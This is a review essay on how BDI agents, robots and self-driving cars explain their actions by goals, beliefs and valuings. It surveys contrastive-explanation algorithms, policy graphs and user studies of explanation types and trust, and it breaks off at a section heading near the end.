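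| Pattern | Answer |
|---|---|
| The nearest goal above the action | I wanted a staff card. |
| The belief that enabled the action | I have a card of my own. |
| The next action or goal | I was about to go to the kitchen. |

These answers are short, and a program can find them easily. However, none of the patterns includes the options the agent didn't choose. "I wanted coffee and I had money" is a true explanation of Jo's trip to the shop, but it doesn't explain why he paid for coffee when he could have had some for free.

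Broekens and colleagues concluded from users' ratings that the best pattern depends on the type of action. Their most important default is to cite the goal above the action. For a step in a sequence, they add the action's enabling condition, and for an action that starts a new phase, they add the enabling condition of the goal above it. They also advise programmers to give each alternative a meaningful sub-goal when writing the tree. A program can't give a useful answer by citing the goal above an action if that goal is named "choose option 2".

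In *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, Winikoff (2026) criticises the earlier work for using fixed patterns instead of a general algorithm, and for not linking to evidence about how people explain themselves. The first criticism is fair, but the second seems a little harsh, since Broekens and colleagues chose BDI agents partly because people use folk psychology to explain behaviour. The fixed patterns also have the advantage of never returning more than a sentence or two, whereas the general function can return a long list.

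### Your own card or a colleague's?

In Winikoff's main example, an agent fetches its own staff card, goes to the kitchen and gets coffee. A colleague's card was also available, the agent had money, and Ann was out. An agent with Jo's priorities would have gone to the shop, so this one must have different preferences. Asked "Why did you get your own card?", the function returns six factors. Asked why the agent got its own card instead of a colleague's, it returns only two of them:

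| Factor | Where it comes from | In the second answer? |
|---|---|---|
| It wanted kitchen coffee | The goal above the action | No |
| It had its own card | The condition for using that card | Yes |
| A staff card was available | The condition for using the kitchen | No |
| Ann was not in her office | The condition that ruled out her office | No |
| It preferred its own card to a colleague's | An open option it passed over | Yes |
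| It preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee | An open option it passed over | No |

Winikoff uses the foil, the alternative the questioner has in mind, as a filter. The function finds the lowest point in the tree that is above both the actual action and the foil. For the two cards, this is the goal of getting a staff card. The function ignores the goals and conditions from that point upwards because they apply equally to both actions. For example, an agent that wanted kitchen coffee would need a card whoever owned it. But the function still examines the choice made at that point, because that choice led to one action rather than the other.

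It also drops the preconditions of earlier actions. Winikoff justifies this with Grice's rules of conversation. Someone who asks only about the card presumably found the earlier actions unsurprising. This assumption is reasonable if she was watching from the start, but not if she has just walked in.

How much the filter removes depends on where the foil is in the tree. Suppose she asks instead why the agent got its own card rather than going to the shop. These two actions share only the goal of getting coffee, so by Winikoff's definition all six factors stay in. The answer would include Ann's absence, which has nothing to do with choosing between the kitchen and the shop, and the preference for the agent's own card, although she hasn't asked whose card it was. The filter removes what the two actions share, but it doesn't check whether each remaining factor helps explain why the agent rejected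 the foil.

If the questioner doesn't state a foil, Winikoff's function finds every valid one, explains the action against each, and combines the answers. A foil is valid if the agent could have done it instead at a point where it had a choice. To avoid searching through everything the agent might have done, the function requires the action and the foil to be possible first steps of different options. For fetching one's own card, the valid foils are fetching a colleague's card, going to Ann's office and going to the shop. The combined answer has all six factors again, because the answer for the shop alone has all six. In this example, the filter shortens the explanation only if the questioner names the colleague's card.

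Some actions have no valid foil. Paying, for example, is the second step at the shop, after the agent has already made its choice. If the questioner asked "Why did you pay?" without naming an alternative, a program that followed the definition literally would return an empty answer. It would need to give the full explanation instead, which at least includes wanting coffee from the shop.

### A thousand random trees

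Winikoff generated 1,000 random trees to test how much shorter contrastive explanations are than full ones. Each tree had at least 20 nodes (goals and actions), at most five levels, and two to five branches below each goal. He based these settings on the 22-node pancake tree from Broekens and colleagues' study. For every action in every tree, he counted the factors in the full explanation and in the contrastive explanation for each valid foil.

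The median contrastive explanation stayed about the same length once the full explanations had more than about ten factors. Contrastive explanations were also much shorter than full ones for the trees of a lift controller and a logistics program, taken from a programming competition. This fits how the filter works, because an action in a bigger tree tends to have more goals above it and more actions before it, and the filter removes most of the factors these produce.

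The test is good evidence about the length of explanations but not about their usefulness. The goals and conditions in the random trees had names like "N12" and "C12", so nobody could judge whether the remaining factors were the ones a person would want. The test also counted every valid foil equally, whereas people presumably ask about some alternatives much more often than others. If they mostly ask about distant ones, such as the shop, the answers they get will usually be longer than the medians.

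### Does Malle's theory fit the machinery?

Winikoff and colleagues took their three kinds of reason from Malle, so these closely match his. Goals represent desires, conditions represent beliefs, and rankings of options represent valuings. The rest of Malle's theory fits less well.

Malle distinguishes a reason from an enabling factor, which explains how an action succeeded. Winikoff writes that some of the beliefs his function returns explain why the agent was able to act, while others explain why it chose to. "I had money" mostly explains why the agent was able to act, but it can also be a reason, because the agent checked whether it had money before choosing the shop. A person explaining a trip to a coffee shop would seldom mention having money. It would be a better answer to "How did you manage to get coffee?", so a program could store the condition once and use it to answer different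 questions.

Accidents are a bigger gap. If a robot drops a cup, the trace won't contain a "drop the cup" action, because the robot never chose to do it. Winikoff's function returns "I didn't" for any action that isn't in the trace, so the robot would deny dropping the cup. People would explain the drop by a cause, such as a wet handle, but a goal-plan tree doesn't include such causes.

An explanation can also include valuings that nobody wrote into the program. Nothing in the tree Winikoff prints ranks the agent's own card above a colleague's. The function infers the preference because both cards were available and the agent took its own. If the agent had picked its own card at random, the function would still report that it preferred that card. Winikoff and colleagues' earlier version partly avoids this problem, because programmers specify preferences between the coffee options in advance.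 Winikoff notes that such information could be added to the new version too.

The other missing category is the causal history of reasons, which covers the background to an agent's reasons. Miller suggests the example of a planning program that chooses one action over another because it costs less. He classes this as a causal history because the program minimises cost whatever its current goal is, much as a thrifty person looks for bargains. In Winikoff and colleagues' scheme, a preference for the cheaper option would be a valuing, and so a reason.

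The better description depends on what the program does when it chooses. If it compares two prices and picks the lower, it has chosen in light of the prices, so "I preferred the cheaper one" is a valuing. "My designers built me to minimise cost" is a causal history, since it explains why the program has that preference. Miller's example seems to conflate the two.

Other programs save money without comparing prices. A programmer might list the options from cheapest to most expensive and have the agent take the first one available. The low price was then the programmer's reason, and the agent's part in the explanation is only that the earlier options were unavailable. Winikoff's function handles this case well because it treats ordered lists as a separate type of choice and adds no valuing for them. Another program might have learned to choose cheap options because its trainers penalised expensive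 ones. Unless it still estimates costs when it acts, its training belongs to the causal history of its choice and cost isn't one of its reasons.

### Finding the disagreement

Each of these methods produces one answer to one question. Dennis and Oren propose a dialogue in which a person and a robot compare their versions of what happened until they find where they differ.

In their example, a rover has to drive to a waypoint, continue to a second location and drill for a sample. It stops at the waypoint, and the human asks why it didn't make the second move. The rover asks why it should have. The human names the plan she expected it to follow and the beliefs that plan requires. They agree that the rover was at the waypoint and had the goal of moving on. But the human thought the terrain was still safe, while the rover had detected at step 15 that it no longer was. The dialogue ends there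 because the human now has the information she was missing.

In another example, a robot inspects barrels on a day when it was due to inspect both barrels and walls. The human thought walls came first, but barrels come first in the robot's list of plans. The dialogue shows that their rankings differ. The robot can't explain why barrels come first, because it has only the order of the list.

The dialogue can't go on forever, because each reply either closes a question or moves back to an earlier time step. Dennis and Oren also prove that if the two sides disagree about which action should have happened, some dialogue will trace the disagreement to a plan one side lacks, a different ranking of plans, or a different perception. This is a stronger guarantee than the other methods offer. The function for BDI agents may return reasons the listener already knows, while the dialogue is a search for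 the belief she lacks or has wrong.

The guarantee assumes that both sides reason perfectly from their own beliefs and plans, so that any disagreement comes from different information. Few people would meet this assumption, and Dennis and Oren acknowledge that a person may forget a belief or fail to apply a rule. In their implementation, the "human" is a second program with its own complete list of plans. Each dialogue may also find only one disagreement, and they leave open how the person should revise her beliefs before starting another.

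The dialogue also has to stop when it reaches a perception. If a faulty sensor reported unsafe terrain, the rover would answer that it perceived unsafe terrain. That accurately explains why it stopped, but an engineer would then want to know why the sensor was wrong.

### A robot that goes to the dishwasher first

A household robot that explained every step would soon become annoying. *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (Wang, Calandra and Klös, 2025) presents one algorithm to decide when a robot should explain itself and another to decide what it should include. Both are based on a small survey of what people would want from such a robot. In the paper's example, a user asks a robot to clear used cups from a table and load them into the dishwasher. The robot is closer to the table but goes to the dishwasher first.

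For each action, the first algorithm keeps a list of the actions a user would expect to follow it. For example, a user would expect the robot to go through a door after opening it. If the robot's next action isn't on the list, the robot gives an explanation and adds the action to the list, so it won't explain that pair again. Programmers can keep a separate list for each user, because someone who didn't hear the request may be puzzled by actions that the person who made it would expect.

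The second algorithm collects conditions from the robot's current plan and from the larger plans that contain it, then looks ahead for the first action that changes one of these conditions. In the example, that action is opening the dishwasher door. So the robot can explain that the dishwasher is closed and that it is going there to open it. This is more helpful than "I am loading the dishwasher", which the user already knows.

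Wang and colleagues built a prototype in Jason, a programming platform for BDI agents, but ran it only in a simulated household. Their description includes conditions from the current plan, but their formula collects conditions only from the larger plans above it. If the closed door is a condition of the current plan alone, the formula as printed would leave it out. For an action in a plan with no larger plan above it, the formula would return no conditions and a list of every remaining step.

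It is also risky to treat a pair of actions as familiar after one explanation. The algorithm records which action followed which, but people are often surprised by the reason for an action rather than the order of events. The robot might go to the dishwasher on Monday because the door is closed, and on Tuesday because it has no clean cups left. If it did the same thing before both trips, it would explain only Monday's.

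### Someone has to write the goals down

All of these methods rely on programmers to supply the agent's goals, conditions and plans, and the explanation can be only as good as these. If the programmers leave out an option that a person would think of, such as making tea, the agent can't explain why it didn't choose it. A misleading name will also end up in the explanation. In one of Winikoff's scenarios, a drone has agreed to deliver supplies, but its full explanation for handing them over mentions a task "to guide the first responder". The mistake could have come from the tree or from the English wording, which Winikoff wrote by hand.

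Many robots and self-driving cars have no such tree. They follow a learned policy, a rule for choosing an action in each situation, often stored in a neural network. Engineers may know what rewards they used in training, but they can't look up the goal behind a particular turn as they can with a BDI agent.

Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2024), in *Intention-aware policy graphs*, try to explain such agents without needing access to their code, training or rewards. They record what an agent does and divide the situations it meets into a limited number of states, which people describe with simple statements such as "there is a pedestrian ahead". They then count how often the agent takes each action in each state, and how often each action leads to each new state. The result is a graph with states as points and actions as the links between them.

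The researchers then propose desires that the agent might have. A desire consists of a set of states and the actions that would fulfil it in those states. For example, a car fulfils the desire to let a pedestrian cross by braking or stopping when a pedestrian is at a crossing ahead. The agent's intention to fulfil a desire, from its current state, is the probability that it will reach one of those states and take one of those actions. Calculating this means finding every path through the graph from the current state to such an action, multiplying the probabilities along each path, and adding up the results.

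Suppose that in the recordings of a car approaching a crossing, a pedestrian appears half the time, and when one does, the car brakes 80 per cent of the time. If the car has no other way to fulfil its desire to let a pedestrian cross, its intention to do so is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. On a quieter street, where a pedestrian appears only a tenth of the time, the intention is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. The car treats pedestrians the same way on both streets, but its "intention" is five times as strong on the busier one.

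Montese (2026), in *Explaining Agent Intentions*, points out that the number mixes how much the agent seems to want something with how achievable it is. Montese proposes also calculating the highest value the agent could reach if it chose every action to fulfil the desire. This maximum is 0.5 on the busy street and 0.1 on the quiet one. The car reaches four-fifths of the maximum on both streets, so the comparison correctly suggests that it is equally inclined to brake on each.

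### Ascribing desires to a car

In *Explaining Autonomous Vehicles with Intention-aware Policy Graphs* (2025), Montese, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues applied the method to 830 recorded drives, each about 20 seconds long. They described each state by 11 features, such as the car's speed and whether a crossing was nearby. The data didn't label the car's actions, so they inferred them from its speed, acceleration and steering. They then listed possible desires, including staying in lane, turning left and stopping for pedestrians.

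The recordings also didn't show whether traffic lights were red or green. Montese and colleagues assumed every light was red and examined how this affected the results. Under this assumption, a car that correctly drives through a green light counts as failing to fulfil its desire to stop. A BDI agent that checked the light's colour could cite it in its explanation.

Their list also includes unsafe desires, such as ignoring pedestrians. A car fulfils this desire if it is travelling at medium or high speed, there are pedestrians ahead, and it does anything other than brake. People would want to know whether the car had detected the pedestrians, since a driver who fails to see someone hasn't decided to ignore him. The graph can't distinguish these cases because its information about pedestrians comes from annotations in the dataset, and it has no record of what the car's software detected. So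 the method ascribes desires and intentions to the car, but it has to treat the observer's description of the scene as the car's beliefs.

The explanations are also weaker than they sound. In Montese's example, the explanation is that a car stopped because it had a high intention to avoid collisions, and stopping achieved that. But the intention is a number calculated from how the car has behaved in similar states, so the explanation is largely that the car stopped because it usually does things that avoid collisions. That could help someone predict the car's behavior, and an unexpectedly low number could alert an engineer to a problem. A BDI agent, by contrast, uses the goal to choose the action.

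Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues know that people can read too much into behaviour, and they measure how reliable and how interpretable each graph is. Reliability and interpretability tend to conflict. A full account of an agent's code would be the most reliable explanation but nearly impossible to follow, while a simple story could be easy to follow but wrong. If the proposed desires leave much of an agent's behaviour unexplained, the researcher can add more. But with enough desires, almost any behaviour will fulfil one, so the researcher needs to test the list on behaviour they didn't use to write it.

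Such methods also usually assume that an agent pursues one goal at a time, or several that don't affect each other. In Montese's example, a car is changing lanes when another vehicle cuts in, and the car brakes. A good explanation would be that the car had meant to change lanes safely but prioritised safety when the other vehicle appeared. Montese is still developing a way to infer such priorities from behaviour. A BDI programmer could write the priority into the tree, as Winikoff and colleagues did with coffee quality and price.

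Winikoff suggests that policy graphs might allow contrastive explanations of agents that have no goal-plan tree. The graph records how often the agent takes each action, so it could show that braking made a collision less likely than swerving would have, but not that the agent considered swerving. Montese also asks whether reliable explanations will remain possible as more agents include language models, which learn by predicting text. If a language model wrote a BDI agent's plans while the agent was running, the function could still report which conditions each plan required, but not why the model wrote it.

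## Whether these explanations help the people who receive them

Even when a program reports its goals and conditions correctly, the report may be of no use to anyone. Take the household robot that explains why it went to the dishwasher before collecting the cups. A researcher who wants to know whether this helps the user could measure five different outcomes:

| Outcome | What the researcher finds out |
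|---|---|
| Preference | Whether she picks this explanation over another |
| Satisfaction | Whether she rates it as good, complete or useful |
| Felt understanding | Whether she thinks she knows how the robot made its decision |
| Correct prediction | Whether she can predict what the robot will do when the dishwasher is already open |
| Calibrated trust | Whether she relies on the robot where it is reliable and checks its work where it isn't |

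Researchers can measure preference, satisfaction and felt understanding by asking users, since these are the users' own opinions. To score users' predictions and how well calibrated their trust is, researchers also need to know what the robot will do and how often it makes mistakes. An explanation that increases trust can do harm if a user already trusts the robot too much, for example if she hands her best crystal to a robot that breaks one glass in ten.

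### Training missions and pancakes

The earliest studies measured people's opinions of the explanations. In *Design and Evaluation of Explainable BDI Agents*, Harbers, van den Bosch and Meyer (2010) argued that people who train for their jobs in virtual scenarios learn more when they understand why the virtual characters act as they do. They wrote four algorithms that explained the characters' actions by beliefs and goals, and asked 20 trainees which explanations they considered most useful. They used the answers to advise which type of explanation to give under which conditions. They did not test whether the explanations helped the trainees learn more.

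Broekens and colleagues asked 30 people to rate explanations of the pancake-making agent's actions for naturalness and usefulness, both forms of satisfaction. The ratings supported their hypothesis that different actions need different types of explanation. A "natural" explanation sounded normal and was one that the participants or other people might give. A "useful" one would help the participant learn to make pancakes. But someone learning a recipe needs different information from someone who wants to know whether the robot will burn the pancakes. "I was about to add the milk" could help a beginner a lot without helping an experienced cook who is wondering why the robot has stopped.

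The best explanation may also depend on the listener. *Personalised Self-Explanation by Robots* (Kaptein, Broekens and colleagues, 2017) compared goal-based and belief-based explanations for children and adults. Kaptein's doctoral thesis, *Explaining Robot Behaviour*, concludes that robots should adapt their explanations because people differ in which type they prefer.

The studies by Harbers and Broekens had only 20 and 30 participants. They are reasonable evidence that no single pattern of explanation suits every action, but much weaker evidence about which pattern suits which action.

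### Why take the bus?

Those studies compared goals with beliefs, and left out Malle's third kind of reason, the valuing. Winikoff and colleagues included it in a survey based on Jo's search for coffee. They told 109 people which coffee he got, then asked them to rank five explanations. For coffee from Ann's office, the five were roughly these:

| Content | Explanation |
|---|---|
| A valuing and a belief | This is the best coffee available, and I had no money. |
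| A specific valuing | This coffee is better than the kitchen's and cheaper than the shop's. |
| A vague valuing | This is the best coffee available. |
| Beliefs | I had no money, and Ann was in her room. |
| A goal and a belief | I wanted coffee, and Ann was in her room. |

People ranked the first two above the rest. The vague valuing usually came last, except among people who read that Jo had gone to the shop, where the coffee really was the best. Two of the three groups also preferred the valuing with a belief to the specific valuing alone. The combination of a goal and an enabling belief, which Harbers had recommended in her thesis, did poorly.

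Winikoff and Sidorenko (2023), in *Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour*, found much the same with a different example. Participants imagined a phone assistant called SAM that buys its user a bus ticket home, although she normally walks or cycles. They ranked five explanations of the purchase:

| Content | Rank |
|---|---|
| Valuing and beliefs | First |
| Valuing, beliefs, desire and link | Joint second |
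| Valuing only | Joint second |
| Beliefs only | Joint last |
| Beliefs and desire | Joint last |

Winikoff and Sidorenko estimated that including a valuing multiplied the odds of people preferring an explanation by about 11, compared with about 2.3 for a belief and 1.7 for a desire. Including a link, which presents one action as preparation for another, such as buying a ticket in order to take the bus, cut the odds by roughly two-thirds. The trainees in Harbers's study had rarely chosen links either. However, only one of SAM's five explanations contained a link, and it was also the longest, so people may have disliked its length rather than the link.

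An effect of eleven is very large, but the scenario favoured valuings. The user wants to know why SAM chose the bus when she could have walked. The lack of a bicycle explains only why she couldn't cycle, and having money explains only how SAM could buy the ticket. Once SAM has bought the ticket, she can already infer that it wants her to catch the bus. Only the valuing, that the bus is quickest and that SAM thought speed mattered most to her, explains why she shouldn't walk. If a flood had closed the footpath, a belief would have answered her question without a valuing. Similarly, Ann's presence explains why Jo could use her machine but not why he passed over the free coffee in the kitchen. Beliefs and goals alone weren't enough in these surveys because the agents were choosing between options that were still open.

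Winikoff and Sidorenko also asked whether each explanation was believable, acceptable and comprehensible. "Comprehensible" meant that the participant understood the explanation, which is easier than understanding SAM. They asked about trust only after participants had seen all five explanations, so we can't tell from the answers which explanation raised trust. Among 74 people, trust in SAM was moderately correlated (0.46) with trust in technology generally.

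### When a goal is news

In the largest of these surveys, *The Role of Perception, Acceptance, and Cognition in the Usefulness of Robot Explanations*, Kopecka, Such and Luck (2024) showed 468 people in the UK 28 actions of an imaginary household robot. Each participant saw seven actions explained by a goal, seven by a belief and seven by both (a "hybrid"). For the other seven, the "explanation" only restated the action. One belief explanation was that the robot prepared a meal because "it was close to a usual mealtime". Participants rated from 1 to 7 how useful each explanation was for understanding the action.

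Each person's seven ratings for a type of explanation add up to a score between 7 and 49. The median was 42 for hybrids, 38 for beliefs, 36 for goals and 20 for restated actions. The difference between beliefs and goals was not significant, but hybrids scored clearly higher than both. Kopecka and colleagues had registered this prediction before collecting the data, which makes the result more convincing. But 36 per cent of participants gave another type a higher score than hybrids.

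People preferred hybrid explanations, which combine a goal and a belief, to simpler ones, but none of the alternatives included a valuing. In the survey about SAM, explanations that combined beliefs with a desire tied for last place. These results are consistent if people prefer a goal and a belief together to either alone, and also want a valuing when the machine had a choice.

Kopecka and colleagues also found that people who liked the robot more gave higher ratings to all four types of explanation. Ratings for restated actions rose with liking at least as steeply as ratings for any other type. A restated action, such as "It prepared a meal because it prepared a meal", contains no information, so a rating of its usefulness must partly reflect how the person feels about the robot or about surveys. The researchers tried to remove this effect by subtracting each person's score for restated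 actions from their other scores, and reported that beliefs then scored higher than goals. But subtracting the same number from two scores can't change which is higher, so the new result presumably comes from running the statistical test on three types instead of four.

Wang and colleagues obtained a very different result for goals. Their participants, 33 students and staff from several academic institutions, read about a kitchen robot that did something unexpected during a household task. They rated explanations out of 5:

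| Content | Average usefulness |
|---|---|
| The conditions that mattered to the current plan | 4.38 |
| Those conditions and an unnecessary further action | 4.06 |
| Many of the robot's current beliefs | 3.88 |
| Many of its current intentions | 3.34 |
| A high-level goal | 1.59 |
| The specific action | 1.53 |

Goals were nearly as useful as beliefs to Kopecka's participants but almost worthless to Wang's. The most likely reason is that Wang's participants already knew the task, so they learned nothing from the goal. Kopecka's participants saw each action on a separate page, so the goal was often new to them. People want whatever they don't already know, as Grice's rules of conversation would predict. A designer therefore can't choose between goals and beliefs without considering what the user has seen and said.

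Wang and colleagues also asked whether people wanted an explanation. With each extra point of surprise on a five-point scale, the odds of wanting one rose by a factor of 3.3. Ratings of explanations for unsurprising actions, such as cooking at mealtimes, may therefore be a poor guide to what people want when a robot surprises them.

### A pancake robot and a rescue drone

All these surveys compared one explanation with another. In 2026, Winikoff recruited adults online and randomly assigned them to receive full explanations, contrastive explanations or no explanation. They read three scenarios about a robot making pancakes and three about a search-and-rescue drone. A program chose the contents of each explanation from a goal-plan tree, and a person put them into English.

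Of the 161 people who responded, 30 failed at least one attention check, such as a question about whether autonomous systems should be made out of cheese. Winikoff excluded another 27 because their answers to a short question about trust didn't match their answers to a longer set of questions. This left 104, or about 35 in each group. The second exclusion is a little worrying because trust was one of the main outcomes, and the explanations may have affected it. Someone whose trust really changed from one scenario to the next could have looked inconsistent.

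At the end, all participants saw both types of explanation for each scenario and chose between them:

| What the machine did | Contrastive explanation | Which type people preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Took ingredients from the cupboard | All the ingredients are at home. | Contrastive |
| Mixed them by hand | I do not have a mixer. | Contrastive |
| Flipped the pancake with a spatula | I have a spatula. | Full |
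| Flew towards a charging station | I was not at the charging station. | Full |
| Gave supplies to a responder | I am with the responder and holding supplies that I haven't yet delivered. | No clear preference |
| Flew towards the depot | I am not holding the supplies and not at the depot. | No clear preference |

Winikoff suggests that people disliked the explanation about the spatula because the program contrasted using it with tossing the pancake. The program therefore left out that the first side was ready, which people may have wanted to hear. The charging station seems an even clearer case. The drone had agreed to guide a responder, and anyone who saw it leave would want to know that its battery was low. The program compared flying to the station with charging the battery, and a low battery is a reason for both, so the filter removed that reason. Contrastive explanations evidently work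 only if the program picks the alternative that the person has in mind. Winikoff recommends letting the user state that alternative.

When each group rated only the type of explanation it had received, full and contrastive explanations scored about the same for quality and amount of detail in every scenario. People preferred one type over the other only when they saw both side by side, which users of a real robot would rarely do.

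The groups did differ in how much they trusted the machines. These are the medians, out of 5:

| Machine | Contrastive | Full | None |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancake robot | 3.5 | 3.0 or 3.17 | 3.33 |
| Rescue drone | 3.67 | 3.0 or 3.17 | 3.5 |

In Winikoff's study, people who read contrastive explanations trusted both machines significantly more than people who read full ones, but neither group differed significantly from people who read no explanation. Winikoff writes in his discussion that full explanations reduced trust compared with none. Median trust was lower with full explanations, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The medians for full explanations were 3.0 for one machine and 3.17 for the other. Winikoff gives them in opposite orders in two passages, so it is unclear which belongs to which machine, but this doesn't affect the conclusions.

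He also asked whether the machine had done what it should. In the first two pancake scenarios, people who had read contrastive explanations were more likely to think so than people who had read full ones. But in the spatula and charging station scenarios, people who had read full explanations were significantly less likely to think so than people who had read no explanation. Participants preferred full explanations to contrastive ones in these same two scenarios, so people may prefer an explanation that lowers their opinion of the machine's decision.

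That could be a good thing. Winikoff treats both machines as trustworthy, so he counts greater trust as a benefit. But it isn't obvious that a drone should leave a responder waiting while it recharges. Someone who learned why it had left and then doubted its decision may have understood the situation better than someone who assumed it had a good reason. Winikoff suspects that the full explanations were too long or complicated. They were certainly clumsy. The robot explained that it hadn't collected the ingredients, that it hadn't collected everything it needed, and that it wanted to collect everything it needed.

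How well people felt they understood differed between the two types in only one of the six scenarios, when the robot mixed by hand. Six tests at the usual significance threshold would produce at least one such result by luck roughly a quarter of the time. People did not have to predict what either machine would do, and neither machine made an obvious mistake that would have shown whether people trusted it too much.

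Kaptein also reports that children may follow a robot's suggestions more often when it doesn't explain them. This finding came from work on a health-support application for children with diabetes. He and his colleagues speculated that explanations put the children off by repeating what they already knew. Following a suggestion is at least behavior rather than a reported opinion, but it isn't evidence of understanding, and whether it benefits the children depends on how good the suggestions are.

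### Satisfied, but no better at predicting

Researchers have also tested whether other kinds of explanation help people predict a program's decisions. *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions* (Celar and Byrne, 2023) reports four experiments in which people saw a series of cases, each with a program's decision and an explanation. In one version, the program judged whether someone was over the alcohol limit for driving. Participants rated how helpful each explanation was, then predicted the program's decisions in new cases.

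With a similar program, Greta Warren and colleagues found in 2023 that counterfactual explanations left people more satisfied and more trusting than causal ones did, but both kinds helped people predict the program's decisions equally well. A researcher who had collected only ratings would have wrongly recommended counterfactual explanations as better for understanding. Counterfactual explanations may still have other uses. Celar and Byrne found that they were better at bringing people's own decisions about driving into line with the program's.

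People often overestimate how well they understand things. In 2002, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people how well they understood devices such as zips, locks and helicopters. The ratings fell after people tried to explain step by step how a device works, and fell again after they faced a question such as how a helicopter goes from hovering to flying forwards. Michael Chromik and colleagues found similar overconfidence in 2021 with a program that predicts whether borrowers will default. Asking users to predict a machine's decisions, and then giving them the right answers, could therefore correct their overconfidence as well as measure it.

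The alcohol experiments show that researchers can use a set of new cases to measure whether an explanation improves prediction, and that the result may not match the ratings. They don't show that explanations based on goals and beliefs fail to improve prediction, because the program applied a simple rule and pursued no goal that changed from case to case.

### "I want" and "I thought"

A robot that explains itself by goals and beliefs usually uses words such as "want" and "think", which could lead people to trust it too much. A user who takes "I want to keep you safe" literally may expect more protection than if the robot had said "collision avoidance is on".

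Winikoff's experiment is mildly reassuring because it suggests that saying "I want" does not, by itself, do much to make people trust a machine. His full explanations, several of which included "I want", did not increase trust compared with no explanation. His contrastive explanations mentioned only conditions, such as not having a mixer, and no wants, and people who read them reported more trust. But the full explanations were also longer and clumsier, and no group read the same facts in mechanical terms. A more smoothly worded "I want", spoken by a robot with a pleasant voice, might increase trust more.

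Companies are probably under commercial pressure to explain their machines in terms of goals. Gyevnar's raters gave higher marks to explanations they thought were more about a car's goals. A company that chose its explanations by customer ratings would gradually come to use more of these, whether or not they helped anyone predict what the car would do.

Mentalistic wording could also affect whom people blame. Suppose a self-driving car hits a white van. The explanation "I thought the road was clear" makes the car sound like a driver who made an honest mistake, while "The detector misses white vehicles in low sun" suggests that somebody should have tested the detector. Both explanations could be true, but the first encourages people to ask whether the car could and should have avoided the van, even though a car can't pay compensation or recall a faulty part.

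Some evidence suggests that explanations can change people's judgements of responsibility without improving their understanding. Winikoff describes a study of self-driving cars that Daniel Omeiza and colleagues published in 2021. The researchers did not detect better understanding of the car in people who received contrastive explanations than in people who received plain answers to "why". But the people who received contrastive explanations were significantly better at assigning accountability for a collision or near miss. The study varied whether the explanation contained a contrast, not whether it contained mental words, so the idea that "I thought" shifts blame from a manufacturer to its car is still a guess, though a plausible one.

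False understanding may be the most serious risk. Everyone knows what "I thought the door was closed" means, so people can easily mistake understanding the sentence for understanding the robot. In 2021, Romain Cadario and colleagues asked people to explain how a doctor, or an AI system, detects whether a skin blemish may be cancerous. Trying to explain the doctor's decision made people realise how little they understood it, but trying to explain the AI system's decision had less of this effect. People may have started with more unfounded confidence about the doctor because they assumed that another person thinks as they do. If so, a machine that describes its decisions in human terms might give people some of the same confidence. Alternatively, people's illusions about machines may be harder to shift, which would be at least as worrying.

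### The comparison still to run

The table shows which opinions each study of explanations by goals and beliefs collected:

| Study | Preference | Satisfaction | Felt understanding | Amount of trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbers and colleagues | Yes | | | |
| Broekens and colleagues | | Yes | | |
| Kaptein and colleagues | Yes | | | |
| Winikoff and colleagues (coffee) | Yes | | | |
| Winikoff and Sidorenko | Yes | Yes | | Yes |
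| Kopecka and colleagues | | Yes | Partly | |
| Wang and colleagues | | Yes | | |
| Winikoff (2026) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

None of these studies scored people's predictions of the machine or checked whether their trust matched its reliability. Nor did any compare explanations based on goals and beliefs with a mechanistic explanation of the same machine. The 2017 proposal needs that comparison because the main alternative to a robot that talks about its goals is one that reports its sensors and thresholds.

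A study could show three groups of people the same journeys by a hospital delivery robot that takes the back corridor. One group would read that the robot wanted to reach the ward quickly and thought the main corridor was blocked. Another would read that its laser scanner had detected an obstacle, which made its route planner rate the main corridor as worse than the back one. The third group would get no explanation. All three groups would then predict what the robot does in new situations.

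The two explanations should help in different situations. If both corridors are blocked, people who know the goal may guess that the robot will try the lift. If someone closes a glass door, people who have read about the laser may realise that the beam could pass through it and the robot may drive into the door. People who think of the robot as wanting to reach the ward would more likely expect it to see the door and go round. An experimenter could therefore make either explanation seem more helpful by choosing the situations. A fair test would use a random sample of the situations the robot encounters at work, including ones where it fails.

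The researchers would also have to separate the effect of the wording from the effect of the content. "It thought the corridor was blocked" and "it had recorded the corridor as blocked" contain the same information about the robot's route, while the sentence about the scanner adds a fact about how the robot detects things. A fourth group could read about the goal and the recorded blockage without any mental words. If this group predicted the robot's behavior as well as the group that read "wanted" and "thought", the help would be coming from the information rather than the mental words.

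To measure calibrated trust, the researchers could ask people before each journey whether they would let the robot go alone or accompany it, then compare their choices with how the journey turned out. Someone who accompanied the robot only past the glass door would have understood it well, even if she said she didn't like the explanation.

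## When the stated reason is not what produced the behaviour

Suppose researchers ran the study with the hospital robot, and the people who had read about its goal predicted its movements best. The description they read could still be false, because a robot that had only learned to avoid the main corridor at busy times might move in much the same way. Whether a machine's stated reasons can be faithful, meaning that they match what actually produced its behaviour, depends largely on how its engineers built it.

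### Looking up a goal or reconstructing one

A BDI agent's explanation cites the goals and conditions that the program used to choose its action. An engineer could check this by deleting a goal and running the program again. The explanation can still be wrong, as when Winikoff's function reports a preference for a card that the agent picked at random. An engineer can find such mistakes by comparing the explanation with the code.

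Nobody writes goals into a trained neural network in this way. Engineers adjust millions of numbers until the network's outputs are good enough, and none of the numbers has a label such as "let cyclists pass". The network may still contain something that works like a goal, though this is disputed. But anyone who says what a car with such a network wanted has to infer the goal from the car's behaviour, the network's training or a partial look inside the network.

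Miller proposed that a system of this kind could keep a separate, approximate model of itself for giving explanations. The network would still choose the actions, but the system would answer questions using the self-model, which would contain goals and beliefs. Designers could then make the self-model simple enough for passengers to understand without removing any of the complexity the network needs for driving.

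Explaining the car's behaviour through a self-model makes the explanations less faithful, because the network makes the decisions. Engineers can measure how often the self-model would make the same decision as the network, but a high score may be less reassuring than it sounds. Even if the two agree on 98 braking decisions out of 100, passengers ask about the surprising ones, which are probably where the two disagree most. The self-model can also match the network's decision but give the wrong reason for it. If glare from a metal sign makes the car brake, a self-model that contains only obstacles and destinations has to attribute the braking to an obstacle.

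### Reading intentions into highlighted words

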